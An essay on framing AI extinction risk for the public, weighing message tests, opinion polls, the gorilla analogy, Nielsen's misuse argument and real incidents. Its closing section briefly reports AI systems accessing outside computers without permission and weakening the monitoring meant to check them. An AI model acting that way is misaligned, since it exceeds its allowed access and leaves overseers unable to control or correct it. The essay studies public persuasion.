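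Jobs ranked first and children second, and the three messages about children were the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents were more likely to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst, and existential risk had the lowest score. The abstract slightly overstates the result when it calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme in every demographic group. It was worst or second worst in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

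The test recorded people's opinions of the messages and did not measure whether they acted on them. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the choice in two ways: which message would make a person most likely to act (for example, by signing a petition or contacting a representative), and which message that person found most compelling. These could be different messages. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. So the theme that won the test may be less effective at getting people to sign petitions than its score suggests.

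The scores are also relative. When people must choose a worst message, one has to come last, even if every message on the list would move them. And three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, did badly enough to bring the theme's average below zero. Without it, the average would have been zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and as worst about equally often. A better or worse message about extinction might have changed that theme's score too.

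Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that warnings of extinction fail for three reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they infer this from research on other subjects. If they are right, the gorilla comparison might avoid the first problem, because the gorillas in it are alive. It would do little about the third, since few people encounter gorillas in daily life, whereas most have had a job or know a child.

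### Is mobilising people the right test?

Campaigners have good reason to care whether a message gets people to act. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% said human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, only about 2% thought it likely and named AI. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, hardly higher than the 6% among voters in general.

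"Don't care" is a harsh description, because a voter can care about an issue and still rank it third. But the poll suggests that convincing more people of the risk would not by itself make AI an election issue. A campaigner with one minute to win signatures should take the message test seriously.

An explanation is meant instead to give people an accurate idea of the danger and some means of judging it. A line about chatbots and children could persuade many people to sign a petition without teaching them why a superintelligence might be hard to control. The gorilla comparison could be the better explanation even if it finished last in a contest of this kind.

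The choice of message also affects which laws people ask for. Parents who sign a petition about chatbots may be satisfied with an age limit, which would do nothing to keep a superintelligence under control. Trippenbach and colleagues hope for more, because separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy eventually merged into environmental policy. They think worries about AI could merge in the same way and lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and liability rules. Those measures would also help with catastrophic risks. But they accept that a campaign could stall at age restrictions or symbolic bans.

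People who care about both jobs and control of AI can say so, but talking only about jobs when they mainly fear losing control hides their real reason, and listeners who find out may stop trusting them.

### What Americans think of the statement

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, showed the Center for AI Safety's statement to 2,407 American adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, a few days after it came out. It estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. In a poll of voters the following month, 70% agreed, so the figure evidently depends on the sample and the method. Even so, about 68% of Americans worried at most a little in their daily lives about the harm AI might do.

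The researchers then asked a new sample to explain their answers. Among people who disagreed, 36% said that other problems mattered more, 23% didn't believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it wasn't a threat yet. Smaller groups argued that people would always control AI (9%), pointed to its benefits (9%) or thought it incapable of doing such harm (5%). Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction. People don't always know why they hold an opinion, so they may have thought of some of these reasons only when asked.

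The most common objection was that other problems were more urgent, probably because the statement puts AI beside nuclear war and pandemics. Many people named those two, and many also mentioned climate change, which the statement leaves out. Younger people who disagreed were especially likely to raise this objection (43%, compared with 28% of older people).

The gorilla comparison avoids this objection because it doesn't rank AI against anything. It also gives a reason to reconsider to people who think humans will always be in control or that AI could never be capable enough, but such people made up at most about one in seven of those who disagreed. The comparison doesn't address the view that the danger is a long way off.

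The dangers in the statement are more familiar than AI. In summer 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any answers. An estimated 58% of the public would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 9% AI. Comparing AI with things people already fear quickly conveys how serious it might be, but it also reminds them of their other worries.

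No newer national poll seems to have used the same sentence. Kestin and Soares used it in 2026, but with an audience that had chosen to hear about the subject. By that autumn, polls that asked other questions had found widespread concern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 25% were not. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives a lower figure from the same month. The 59% from 2023 and the 73% from 2026 do not show that concern has risen, because agreeing that a risk deserves priority is different from fearing that something could happen or thinking it likely. Jain's figure for people who thought extinction likely was only 27%.

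Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report a poll closer to the gorilla problem. About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. In the message test a year earlier, jobs had come first and existential risk last. The method may explain much of the difference, since people answering the newer poll could call both things important instead of choosing between them. The year of news in between may also have mattered. "Human control" may also be an easier idea to support than preventing extinction, which would be encouraging for anyone who uses the gorilla comparison, because the comparison is about control.

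### Nielsen's objection

Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the usual emphasis on rogue machines has been a mistake. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He notes that people sometimes sum up the danger by saying that humans should be as wary of more capable successors as chimpanzees ought to be of humans. The discussion then turns to whether machines could really get out of control. Many people are used to technology that someone ultimately controls, so they find a loss of control implausible and may dismiss existential risk altogether.

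Nielsen argues that the power superintelligence would provide, whether people or machines wielded it, is a more basic danger than a machine takeover, which he doesn't rule out. Science might one day uncover what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of killing nearly everyone. Superintelligence could speed up the discovery of such technologies and make them available to people who now lack the skill to use them.

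His main example is a doomsday cult that asks a superintelligence to help it cause a pandemic. A company can train its own system to refuse, but armies, open-source groups and others will want systems with fewer restrictions, and the methods for building a safe system can easily be adapted to build an unsafe one. The cult could therefore still get its weapon even if humans had solved the control problem in the sense that every machine did exactly what its owner asked.

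Nielsen therefore thinks work on making AI obey people can increase the danger, because it makes AI easier to sell. Many AI safety researchers would dislike this conclusion. For example, training on people's ratings of its answers made ChatGPT much more polite, and its success helped start an expensive race to build more powerful systems. He would put more effort into governance and defences outside the AI companies, though he says he doesn't know exactly what would work.

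Nielsen also has a different answer to the objection that someone could just turn the machines off. Bostrom used chimpanzees to argue that a clever adversary would anticipate the attempt. Nielsen asks whether society could turn off Facebook or X if they turned out to do more harm than good. It would be hard because so many people and powerful interests depend on them, and this difficulty doesn't depend on machines outwitting anybody. His argument may therefore persuade people who can't imagine a scheming machine.

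Some evidence suggests that the public worries more about human misuse of AI than about AI acting on its own, though Nielsen has no survey showing how many people dismiss existential risk for the reason he gives. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The AI Impacts polls provided weak evidence of the same pattern. Yet most people no longer find the idea of a rogue machine far-fetched. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Nielsen was writing mainly about disagreements between well-informed people, who may be harder to persuade.

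Nielsen's framing can also mislead people. Listeners who hear about cults and armies may think of AI as a weapon, and the obvious remedy for a dangerous weapon is to keep it away from bad people. That wouldn't help if the machine disobeyed even well-meaning owners. Nielsen complains that people already misread him as worried only about misuse. The gorilla comparison has the opposite weakness, since it includes no one who uses the more intelligent party for their own ends. A speaker who wants to cover both dangers will probably need more than one image.

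### Real incidents as an opening

With all of these framings, people have to imagine something or reason from another subject. In 2026 speakers gained an alternative, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases of misbehavior by their own AI systems. Some systems accessed outside computers without permission, and some weakened the monitoring meant to keep them in check.

News writers already use events like these in place of an analogy. Quinnipiac's press release begins with recent warnings about rogue AI agents (agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Ortutay and Sanders write that the risk of AI evading human control was "once the stuff of science fiction" but has become a more pressing concern. 80,000 Hours had also replaced the analogy with real events by 2025.

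An incident has clear advantages over the gorilla image. The objection that gorillas didn't design humans doesn't apply, because an incident involves a system that people built. The company that built it is plainly responsible, and the obvious remedy is better testing before release. That remedy is popular, with 86% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll supporting making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if it slowed them down. Incidents also counter some of the objections to the Center for AI Safety's statement. For example, it is hard to maintain that AI can't do anything its makers don't want once they have reported that it did.

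How convincing a warning is also depends on its source. In the same poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so a general warning from one of them may not persuade many people. A company's report of its own embarrassing failure should be more believable, though a cynic could suspect the company of advertising how powerful its products are.

Incidents lack scale. A system that breaks into a computer during a badly run test causes a problem for some engineers and the computer's owner, and a sceptic can reasonably say that the company should run its tests more carefully. Companies can also only disclose the cases that somebody noticed, and in most of these people could still investigate and correct what had gone wrong, which the gorillas can't do. A listener could therefore conclude that human control is working.

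There is also no good evidence yet that incidents change minds. In September 2026, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Quinnipiac reports that this had changed little since March, although several of the disclosures came in between. But the question was about daily life, and someone could become much more afraid of losing control of AI without expecting any trouble from it at work or at home.

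AI incidents have probably replaced the gorilla image as a way to persuade people that a machine acting against human wishes is worth discussing at all. But they can't show what it would be like for a whole species to lose its say over the future. A speaker could start with an incident and bring in the gorillas when someone asks why one company's faulty software should matter to everybody else.
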